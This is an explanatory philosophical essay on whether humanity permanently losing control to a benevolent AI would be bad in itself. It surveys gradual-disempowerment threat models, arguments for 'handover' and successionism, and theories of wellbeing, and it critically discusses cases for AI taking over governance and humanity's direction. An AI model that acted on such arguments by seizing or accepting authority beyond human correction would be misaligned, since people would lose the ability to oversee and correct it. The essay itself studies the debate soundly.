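# Is human disempowerment bad in itself if AI secures human welfare?

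## What disempowerment is, and whether human welfare could survive it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or to influence how their civilization goes. Most writers who worry about it fear what would follow, such as destitution or extinction. A thought experiment, the stipulated case, isolates the separate question of whether the loss would be bad in itself. In it, humans permanently lose control of their civilization to AI but fare at least as well as they would have in control.

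People now argue over the case because some people building advanced AI expect something close to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. In November 2026, executives of rival AI companies publicly disagreed about whether humanity should ever give AI that kind of authority.

Handover means deliberately giving AI power over humanity's future. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it does suggest that the view is not fringe in that community.

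### Relative, absolute and permanent disempowerment

Most writers start from the definition in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), where humans are disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper describes how people could lose influence through many small steps, without any AI revolt.

The paper describes a milder and a more extreme form of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. The paper's cultural example is many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure even basic needs in a nominally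 rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The line between relative and absolute disempowerment is not sharp. Kulveit and colleagues also class people as absolutely disempowered if they live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. These people's basic needs are met, but they cannot secure those needs themselves. The same is true of people in the stipulated case, although they live far better than cattle, and it makes most sense to treat their situation as relative disempowerment taken to its limit.

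In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen despite material prosperity. Delegating a task to AI is not enough to count as permanent disempowerment. A city can let an AI run its water supply and still control it, as long as residents keep the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The city loses control if these safeguards exist formally but no longer work in practice.

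### Kinds of value and theories of wellbeing

Whether the stipulated case contains a loss depends on what kind of value human control has. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, as money is. It has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake. Constitutive value falls between these two. Something has it if it is part of a larger good, as trust is part of friendship and not merely a cause of it.

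A vote could be valuable because it helps remove bad governments, because it is part of living as a free citizen, or because having a say matters in itself. Only the first kind of value, which is instrumental, automatically disappears when somebody guarantees the results.

The word "welfare" in the stipulated case needs similar care, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. There are three standard theories:

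- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering.
- Desire theories: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.
- Objective list theories: certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

If hedonism is true, the stipulated case is easy to describe, since people can be content without controlling anything. It is harder to describe on a desire theory, because many people want humanity to run its own affairs, and the AI would have to make up for frustrating that desire. If welfare consists of a list of objective goods that includes autonomy, the AI would have to provide enough of the other goods to make up for the lost autonomy, and some may doubt that any amount is enough. "At least as well" therefore has to mean at least as well overall, after counting whatever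 the loss of control takes away from each person's welfare.

### Why welfare might depend on power

The best-known argument against letting human influence slip away does not rely on any of these distinctions. It holds that welfare would not last. Kulveit and colleagues make the case in six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want at present, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
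2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the dependence, and people's deliberate steering loses force with it.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
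5. The systems shape one another, so drift in one worsens drift in the others.
6. Humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes and, at the extreme, unable to feed or protect themselves.

The argument relies mainly on the claim about dependence. Firms serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them have because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of gross domestic product, and the share paid to labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Culture has a cruder safeguard, in that an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die with them. An ideology that AI systems could carry and spread could survive without them.

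Disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to those that don't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. The winning companies can then use their profits to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further disempowerment easier. The early stages might not feel like decline. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

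The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue. Because it hardly needs to tax its citizens, they participate less in politics, and the government can spend its wealth on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have similarly little reason to give its citizens representation.

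The comparison with rentier states makes it plausible that people would lose influence, but how much welfare they would lose with it remains a guess. Several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with generous services but give them very little say in government. However, oil states still employ human police and clerks, which restrains them in a way that a fully automated state would not be restrained.

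### An instrumental argument with one stray sentence

In this argument, human influence matters because it keeps institutions giving people what they want. The paper defines a system's "alignment" as the degree to which it satisfies human wants, and explicitly leaves aside whether existing institutions are ethical or just. Without the prediction that institutions will stop giving people what they want, the six claims give no reason to object to disempowerment.

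Kulveit and colleagues go further when discussing the economy. They write that even if relative disempowerment did not push quality of life below current levels, it would be an "enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. They seem to be claiming that control matters apart from welfare.

"Potential" could refer to missing welfare, since quality of life could stay above today's level and still fall far short of what humans would have achieved in charge. The stipulated case rules out this reading because its inhabitants do at least as well as they would have done in control, not just as well as people do now. If their lives or their civilization still lack something, it has to be the choosing itself. The paper hints that this loss would be bad in itself, but its detailed argument is instrumental and doesn't support that stronger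 claim. Its section on culture leans the other way, calling relative disempowerment "not obviously bad in and of itself" before turning to the harmful drift that might follow.

### Could welfare stay secure without power?

Property looks like the simplest protection. If AI makes the economy many times larger, people who own even a tiny share of it could live very well without working or deciding anything. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would keep people powerful. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats who lost power still lived comfortably, though. Enforcement is a more serious worry. Shares and land titles are worth something only while courts and police uphold them, and in this scenario AI systems do the work of both, so humans might be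 too weak to make them respect those titles.

Redistribution has a related problem. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone a good income, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it for their income, which would give it economic leverage over them as they became less able to hold it to account. On this argument, the payments might continue, but citizens would have no good way to make sure they did.

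A reliably benevolent AI is a much harder case for the argument. The claim about dependence concerns institutions that need people and treat them well for that reason. An AI that wanted people to flourish would treat them well even if it didn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because each system can do its job as specified while society as a whole drifts. This is a good objection to a world of competing AIs that serve different people and organizations, but it has less force against AIs that hold lasting authority over society and care about where it is going.

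The remaining question is whether AI would secure human welfare reliably. Suppose such an arrangement had a constant 1 percent chance each year of becoming harmful to people, who could not correct it. Its chance of lasting a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. On this view, human power is worth having as insurance, which matters most when a mistake would be permanent. The calculation is only an illustration, since a stable AI might become safer over time. Human government also carries a yearly risk of disaster, so the proper comparison is between the two risks.

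Some think that comparison favours AI. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs because they are less likely than humans to make horrendous moral errors. But the essay is also concerned with digital minds, which humans might badly mistreat. An AI that weighed everyone's interests correctly might not put human welfare first, so even a sound argument for its moral judgement would not quite guarantee that it would secure human welfare, as the question assumes.

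The argument has also been criticised for assuming that people would not resist. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper describes feedback that speeds up disempowerment but neglects feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained for limits on AI in 2023. Political systems also differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of human power less likely.

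Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that coordination would be difficult because money, policy and opinion all push the same way, and that a state with advanced AI might detect and stop unrest before it had any effect. They also propose ways to intervene, so the charge that they picture a passive public is somewhat overstated. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so Jedlička is most convincing about the years before that need disappears. The criticism gives reason to think disempowerment is less likely, but not that powerless people would be any safer if it happened.

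### What the stipulation removes, and whether it is idle

In the stipulated case, we set all of these questions aside and assume that the AI is benevolent and will stay so, that the payments arrive, and that nobody goes hungry. Anyone who still objects to disempowerment in that case has to explain what else is wrong with it.

Some people see little point in imagining disempowerment with welfare guaranteed. If welfare depends on power, the case will never happen, and nobody choosing a policy will ever have that guarantee. People's reactions to the case are also questionable evidence, because those who recoil from it may be responding to a danger that they have agreed to ignore but still partly believe in.

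The second complaint is a fair warning about how much to trust gut reactions. The first is weaker than it seems, because the worth of control affects real choices made under risk. Let *w* be the value of human welfare if it survives, and *c* the additional worth, if any, of humans being in charge. Let *p* be the probability that welfare survives under human control and *q* the probability that it survives handover. Counting a future in which welfare fails as zero, handover is the better bet when

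*q* × *w* > *p* × (*w* + *c*).

If control has no worth of its own, *c* is zero and any gain in safety justifies handover. Suppose instead that *c* is a quarter of *w* and *p* is 80 percent. The right-hand side then equals *w*, so even a perfectly safe handover is only as good as keeping control. Nobody knows the real numbers, and some would deny that the two values can be measured on one scale. But even someone with excellent forecasts can't reach a settled view about handover without a view about *c*.

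### Bad is not the same as avoidable

Much of the public argument confuses whether losing control would be bad with whether anyone can prevent it. The AI lab employee whom Teslo quotes separates the two questions. He thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the only future he can see for humanity after it is permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI. He does not prefer that future, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying. His views don't imply that human control lacks value.

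Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, takes up this resignation in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes over the running of companies and governments. He said people share this expectation because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball opposes this future and denies that it is inevitable.

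Ball's evidence against inevitability is that believers in the consensus would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This suggests that they expected change too quickly. It is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, whose model has wages rising before they collapse, so both sides would predict a healthy labour market at an early stage. Ball admits that he could be wrong. The Harvard Crimson reported that he told the audience many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

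The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover as much as Ball does and is far more pessimistic about the alternatives. He knows of only one plan that avoids handover and is not at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligence. The others seem to him either to involve something worse or to be too unstable to last. One example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's idea of using monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. It needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. This is one well-read critic's survey of existing plans, and a better plan could turn up, which he says he would welcome.

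Refraining would not require giving up AI. Machines could replace people wholesale only if they combined high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Systems that lack one of these still need people to supply it. A ban on the full combination would preserve the dependence on humans that currently protects people, and would leave medicine and science with many powerful tools. It is uncertain whether such a ban could hold. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that hold back may be overtaken by those that do not.

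If Mowshowitz is right about the options, holding back means giving up whatever cures and wealth superintelligence would have brought. How much of that is worth giving up depends partly on how great the danger is, and partly on whether human control would still be worth anything once the danger was gone.

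## The view that human power matters only as a means

People who think that nothing would be missing from the stipulated case usually start from welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only thing that makes outcomes better or worse. Their argument runs:

1. Only wellbeing makes one outcome better or worse than another.
2. In the stipulated case, wellbeing is no lower than it would be under human control.
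3. So the stipulated case is no worse than human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The best-known defenders of the first premise are utilitarians, who hold that people ought to produce the largest total wellbeing. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, can accept the premise too. Williams describes support for handover as mainstream among effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and owes a lot to utilitarian philosophers. Some of that support may come from welfarism, and some from fear that the alternatives to handover are worse.

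The stipulation covers only humans, so the second premise is not true by definition, although it looks that way. Welfarists count the wellbeing of any being that has it. If the AI systems running the economy could suffer, the outcome might be much worse even if every human lived well. The premise must therefore be that nobody's wellbeing is lower, whether human, animal or digital.

### Is wellbeing all that matters?

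The simplest argument for the first premise is that it seems odd to call an outcome worse when it is worse for no one. If everyone in the stipulated case does at least as well over their whole life, nobody can complain on their own behalf.

Amartya Sen (1979) gives a counterexample to welfarism in *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements*. One person is hungry and another eats well. In one version, the well-fed person gives up some food. In the other, the hungry person is a sadist and tortures the well-fed one. Sen chooses the numbers so that each person ends up with the same wellbeing in both versions. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, which most people find hard to believe.

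Sen's example is good evidence that how people come by their wellbeing can matter. It doesn't show that control over civilization matters in this way, because the torture victim suffers a direct assault and the people in the stipulated case do not.

Welfarists can also try to explain away the feeling that control matters. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first want money and power for what they bring, then come to want them for their own sake. After a long history of needing power for protection, people might feel that losing it is bad even when they no longer fear any harm. This is a further reason to distrust gut reactions to the stipulated case, but a weak one, because friendship presumably also began as something useful, and few people conclude that it is worth having only for its benefits.

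Even if the argument succeeds, it may show less than supporters of handover want, because it only compares outcomes. Someone can act wrongly in bringing about an outcome that is no worse. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient, even if the patient recovers fully. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into a handover, and the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) states his own refusal in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. A welfarist can agree with both that nobody may impose AI rule on people who reject it. Utilitarians find it harder to agree, since they judge acts by their outcomes.

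### Government as a service

The philosopher Richard Arneson applies similar reasoning to democracy. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that the choice between democracy and autocracy should depend on which gives better results. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. Parents may control a young child's life because this is good for the child, and they lose that authority if they use it badly. Arneson holds that political power needs the same kind of justification.

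Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives in modern conditions. But a competent, benevolent AI would be a new alternative. If it reliably governed better than a democracy, then on his account, people would have no right to keep the vote.

The results Arneson cares about include respect for people's other moral rights as well as welfare, so an AI that made people happy while imprisoning dissidents would fail his test. His argument is about power over others, so someone could accept it and still think that each person has a strong claim to run their own life.

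The blogger Scott Alexander applies this kind of argument to AI in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats the state as a service provider and its work as something machines may take over, like other work. If people want safe streets and fair courts from government, they seem to have little reason to insist that humans provide them. Similarly, few passengers would prefer a more dangerous train because a person was driving it.

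Alexander goes further than automating services. Teslo reads him as favouring the most complete of several forms of AI rule, in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then let it arrange the world as it thinks best. Alexander writes that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

The comparison with a service provider supports the automation much better than it supports the permanent authority. Customers decide what to buy and can dismiss a provider, whereas an AI that chose humanity's direction would decide what the service was for, and nobody could dismiss it. Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned is meant to make dismissal unnecessary, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone could establish that the condition holds, which Teslo doubts.

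Zhou thinks no AI could meet the condition. He argues that every person and every society is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to align with. Any permanent settlement among those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist it.

Zhou's objection is a serious problem for the idea of an AI that does what humanity wants. It is less of a problem for a welfarist, who needs the AI only to make people's lives go well, because someone can lose every political argument and still have a good life. The objection works against the welfarist only if being on the losing side forever is bad even for people who live well, which is close to the point in dispute.

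### How much would control have to be worth?

If welfare would be equally high under humans and AI, greater safety is the only possible reason to hand power to AI. But supporters of a handover usually expect AI to govern better as well, and a made-up example shows how far better government could offset the risk of a handover and the value of human control.

Suppose that wellbeing is 60 under human control, 90 under an AI that stays benevolent and 0 under one that does not. Let *p* now be the chance that the AI stays benevolent, and *k* the worth of human control for its own sake, in the same units. Handover is then the better bet when

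90*p* > 60 + *k*.

When *k* is 0, handover is better if *p* is above 0.67. When *k* is 15, *p* must be above 0.83. When *k* is more than 30, handover is worse even if the AI is certain to stay benevolent. In the strict version of the stipulated case, where AI provides exactly the 60 that humans would have had, any positive *k* makes handover worse.

The result depends heavily on how much better life would be under a benevolent AI. If such an AI would produce 600 instead of 90, handover is better when *p* exceeds 0.10 if *k* is 0, and when *p* exceeds 0.125 if *k* is 15. Someone who expects superintelligence to make life ten times better can therefore value human control quite highly and still find that it hardly affects the decision. To resist this conclusion, defenders of human control would have to say that control is worth more as the stakes grow, or that no amount of wellbeing can make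 up for losing it.

A welfarist has no reason to hurry, though. Suppose that *k* is 0 and *p* is 0.8. An immediate handover is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, which is more than the 60 from keeping control. If people could first run a perfect test of whether the AI would stay benevolent, and keep control if it failed, the expected value would rise to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84. Even someone who cares only about wellbeing would therefore have reason to run the test, provided that the delay and expense lost fewer than 12 points. No real test would be perfect, and rivals might not wait. But the example shows that someone can value control only as a means and still have reason to delay a handover when the odds look good.

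### Successionism

Welfarists who accept human disempowerment if AI secures human welfare still assume that people will exist. Successionists go further and hold that it is acceptable for AI to replace humans as the leading form of mind. Some of them would accept human extinction, while others imagine humans surviving on the margins. Teslo says the position does not seem common in San Francisco, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took their place.

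The aim of maximising total wellbeing could in principle support this view. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe possible digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Someone who only wanted to maximise total wellbeing might then prefer to give such minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, and they look for arrangements in which humans and digital minds could both flourish. Most prominent successionists appeal to something other than wellbeing.

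The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the position its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he regards advanced machines as humanity's offspring, which will carry on its culture after leaving its biology behind. In *Robot* (1999), he adds that people should give these offspring every advantage and withdraw once they have nothing left to contribute. He expects the machines to look after humans in a comfortable retirement, but he welcomes them because he values the continuation and growth of intelligence.

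Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), makes a similar case in his talk *AI Succession* (2023). He has since described a cosmic sequence from dust to stars, planets, life and finally entities that minds design, and he thinks humans should be proud of starting the last stage. This argument appeals to intelligence and complexity. Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable, because humanity has no unified government that could prevent it and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He might be right about that, but the inevitability of succession is not a reason to be proud of it.

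Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has said little publicly on the subject, so his views are known mainly from other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page, arguing with Elon Musk at a party, called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, expected a good outcome if people let digital minds go free, and accused Musk of being "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of his own species. The accusation has some force against anyone who thinks suffering matters less in a machine, but less against someone who wants humans to keep a say in their own future, since that person can want the same for other minds.

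Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, is more demanding. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he says that humans should want to be succeeded only by an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future. He requires it to be conscious and to keep expanding the range of what life can do and experience. The first requirement is close to an appeal to wellbeing, because only conscious beings can have good or bad experiences, but the second is a separate ideal.

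Versions of successionism that value intelligence or complexity have trouble accounting for the importance of consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with extraordinary wealth and technology but no conscious beings, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Those versions could count this society as a triumph, while a welfarist would find nothing good in it. Welfarism and successionism can therefore disagree about the same future, even though both deny that human control has value in itself.

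### Musk's biological bootloader

Musk's position has changed a great deal since his argument with Page. *The Silicon Man* (2026), an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, traces his use of the bootloader metaphor. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. In August 2014, Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025, he repeated the prediction without expressing that hope.

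By 5 October, when IBTimes UK published *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk was presenting the bootloader role as a possible success. Teslo quotes him as saying that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". His forecast had hardly changed since 2014, but he now judged it more favourably. Davis notes that Musk once called human consciousness a rare light in the universe. In the new remark, he praises the spread of intelligence but doesn't say whether anything would be conscious.

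Musk does not seem to want humans to die out. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he argues that humans cannot keep control of machines a million times smarter than they are. He compares future humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people mostly watch from a distance. He wants to train AI to be curious and seek the truth so that it will find human civilization worth studying. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Musk has also compared future humans to pet Labradors, while backing brain-enhancing technology so that people can keep up.

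An AI's curiosity about humans would be a poor guarantee of their wellbeing. People have long been curious about chimpanzees, and for much of that time they satisfied their curiosity by experimenting on them. Curiosity would give an AI a reason to keep some humans around, but it would have a reason to treat them well only if it also cared about them. A reserve where AI keeps humans out of curiosity therefore falls short of the case under discussion, in which good treatment is certain.

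### Did humans ever control the future?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejects the idea that humans have any control to lose. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that much of the worry about AI is really worry about change. Values have shifted throughout history and would keep shifting without AI. A medieval peasant who saw the modern world might be appalled by its religion, families and politics. Each generation gives way to descendants it can influence but not control, and Hanson thinks people should see AIs as descendants too.

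His argument seriously weakens one objection to AI rule. Someone who opposes AI rule only because the distant future would contain strange values should also oppose a distant human future, which would contain them too. Preventing such values would mean stopping human culture from changing, which hardly anyone wants. Parents who tried to decide their great-grandchildren's beliefs would seem tyrannical, even if they meant well.

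The comparison between AIs and children is less convincing. Besides inheriting a culture, children feel pain and hunger, form attachments and grow old much as their parents did, which limits how far their values can drift. AIs learn from human writing but need not share any of these traits. AI developers also have far more influence over their systems' values than parents have over a child's, and so bear more responsibility for them.

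A larger difference is who loses power. When children take over from their parents, the parents give up control near the end of their lives to the next humans who will have to live with the results. A permanent handover to AI takes control from people still alive and from every human born after them. As Hanson says, no generation has controlled the far future. But each has had some control over its own time, however unequally people shared it. In the stipulated case no later generation would have any, and Hanson's argument does not address that loss.

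### Between control and letting go

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, examines both sides of this disagreement in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays on how beings with different values should treat each other and share power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) He criticises both the urge to control everything and the urge to let go.

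Carlsmith traces the urge to control to an outlook he calls "deep atheism", a refusal to trust that either nature or intelligence will turn out to be good. On this outlook, a very capable AI with slightly wrong values might produce a worthless future, so people must get its values exactly right. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously, but he points out that the same reasoning applies to people. Their values differ too, and anyone who gave another person unlimited power might dislike the result. A person who applied the argument consistently would distrust everybody else and try to steer the whole future alone.

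Carlsmith's example of letting go is Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska, loved them, and died in 2003 when a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness but not his assumption that the bears would return it. He similarly warns successionists that a new and powerful mind is not necessarily good, and that yielding to it because it is new and powerful would be surrendering to power.

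Carlsmith thinks humans have obligations to other minds whether or not those minds share human values. If AIs can suffer or have interests, people should not abuse or exploit them, and should look for ways to live alongside them. He draws on the liberal practice of respecting boundaries, under which neighbours with incompatible ideals leave each other's bodies and property alone. The same practice allows people to defend themselves against a mind that would kill them or seize their property, and to keep acting on their own values without first proving that those values are the best in the universe.

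Unlike welfarists, Carlsmith can therefore condemn an AI takeover itself as well as its results. His view is less clear about a handover that people freely chose. It would not violate the boundaries of those who agreed to it, but their descendants would live under the arrangement without having had a choice.

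## Agency as part of a good human life

Someone who accepts that only wellbeing matters can still object to disempowerment if agency, the capacity to form one's own aims and make a difference by acting on them, is part of wellbeing. In that case, an AI that took over every important decision would leave people's welfare incomplete, however comfortable they were.

### What each theory of wellbeing implies

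A hedonist need not think that disempowered people lack anything if AI secures their welfare. People enjoy making decisions and finishing hard projects, so the AI would have to let them continue or give them other pleasures instead. It could also give them a false impression of being in charge. According to hedonism, this impression would be as good for them as actually being in charge, provided nobody discovered it was false.

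On a desire theory, whether losing agency makes a person's life worse depends on what that person wants. Someone who wants to run their own business loses something if an AI runs it for them, even if the AI makes more profit. It is less clear whether a person is worse off when their desire for humanity to govern itself is frustrated. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it, and it seems odd to say that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about a person's own life. On that version, losing control of civilization lowers welfare only for people who see helping to run it as part of their own lives, as a politician or a campaigner might.

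It also matters how people came to want what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, after a few generations of AI rule, perhaps almost no one would want to make important decisions, and the simplest desire theory implies that they would lack nothing. A theorist who finds this absurd can count only the desires people would keep if they understood where those desires came from. That probably excludes contentment engineered by an AI, but it is less clear whether it excludes an ordinary loss of interest. For example, few people today want to manage a feudal estate, and this doesn't make their lives worse.

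Objective list theories give agency the firmest place in a good life, if it is on the list. James Griffin's list in *Well-Being* (1986) includes choosing one's own course through life. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists both the ability to plan one's own life and control over one's environment, including effective participation in politics. Nussbaum is describing what a just society owes its members, but an objective list theorist could adopt her list. Everyone in the stipulated case would then lack at least one of the things that make a life good.

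Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, calls the loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and compares its rule to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot. If he is right, nobody could lose their autonomy and fare as well as before, so AI could not disempower humans and still secure their welfare.

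Krook's main supporting example is the "happy slave" described by pro-slavery writers in the American South. He answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a good answer to the slaveholders, but it doesn't establish Krook's premise, because if the slaves were miserable, we can't use their case to test whether real happiness would make up for lost autonomy. People also give up some autonomy whenever they take a job or join an army, so other benefits seem able to make up for at least partial losses.

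### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gave the standard test of whether anything besides pleasure matters. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in for life, which would be a mistake if pleasure were all that mattered. He thinks they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

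*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that the refusal might instead reflect risk aversion and status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. In earlier experiments, De Brigard reversed the choice, telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13 percent when real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

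The reversed scenario is also open to status quo bias, since the machine is now the status quo. The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to avoid this by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Of 82 people, 54.5 percent said Boris should choose the machine. Only 16 percent of another group said they would plug into the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

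Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a flaw in this version too. Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable, so someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. He didn't let them answer that it made no difference, but he asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The survey was small, but it is good evidence that few people are pure hedonists. Together with Weijers's result, it suggests that many people care about reality but would give it up for enough pleasure.

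Rowland's subjects may have been rejecting deception rather than the loss of agency. People in the stipulated case live in the real world and may know exactly who runs it. Nozick briefly considers a closer case, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever a person would have brought about. Nobody is deceived and every project succeeds. Nozick still objects, because he finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He doesn't develop the thought, and the surveys did not cover the result machine. The evidence that people value acting, as distinct from being in touch with reality, is therefore weaker than the fame of the experience machine might suggest.

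### Running a life and running a civilization

Almost no one today has much influence over civilization. A voter in a country of a hundred million people has almost no effect on the country's direction, but still chooses a partner, an occupation and a place to live. An AI could hold all the authority over civilization and still leave those choices to people. Whether disempowerment would deprive people of the agency that a good life needs depends on how the AI helped them.

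Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took up this problem in a 2008–2009 essay series on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make life in a very good future worth living. The entry *Fun theory* on the forum LessWrong lists love, learning and challenge among the many things people need besides pleasure. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that very powerful help can harm people by breaking the link between their choices and what happens to them, and by removing the pressure to use their own strength.

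His example of the broken link involves an AI that predicts someone will earn $999,750. The AI wants this person to have at least $1 million, so it hands over $250. The person seems to have earned almost all of the money. But if they had done nothing, the AI would have given them the full million. Writing *e* for what they earn, they end up with

max(*e*, 1,000,000),

so nothing they do makes any difference unless they earn more than a million. An AI that gave them a flat million and then left them alone would leave them with 1,000,000 + *e*. It would be far more generous, and every dollar they earned would still count.

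If an AI made sure that everyone reached the same level of wellbeing whatever they did, people could choose what kind of life to have but not how well it went. Hiding the AI's help would not solve this problem for Yudkowsky, because he thinks people may reasonably want to steer their lives, not merely believe that they do. He suggests giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, so that they can shape their own futures. They would use these rules as engineers use gravity, without asking anyone for favours. An AI could design such a world and then stand back, so people could steer their lives in this sense without having any say over the rules.

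Yudkowsky asks for more in *Amputation of Destiny*, which discusses the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its human citizens live for about 400 years in health and plenty, while superintelligent Minds run their society. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have replaced the humans as main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, whose power makes the children's part in the war unnecessary. He asks whether people wouldn't prefer to have the same technology, wealth and freedom without any Minds. The Minds do not need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed."

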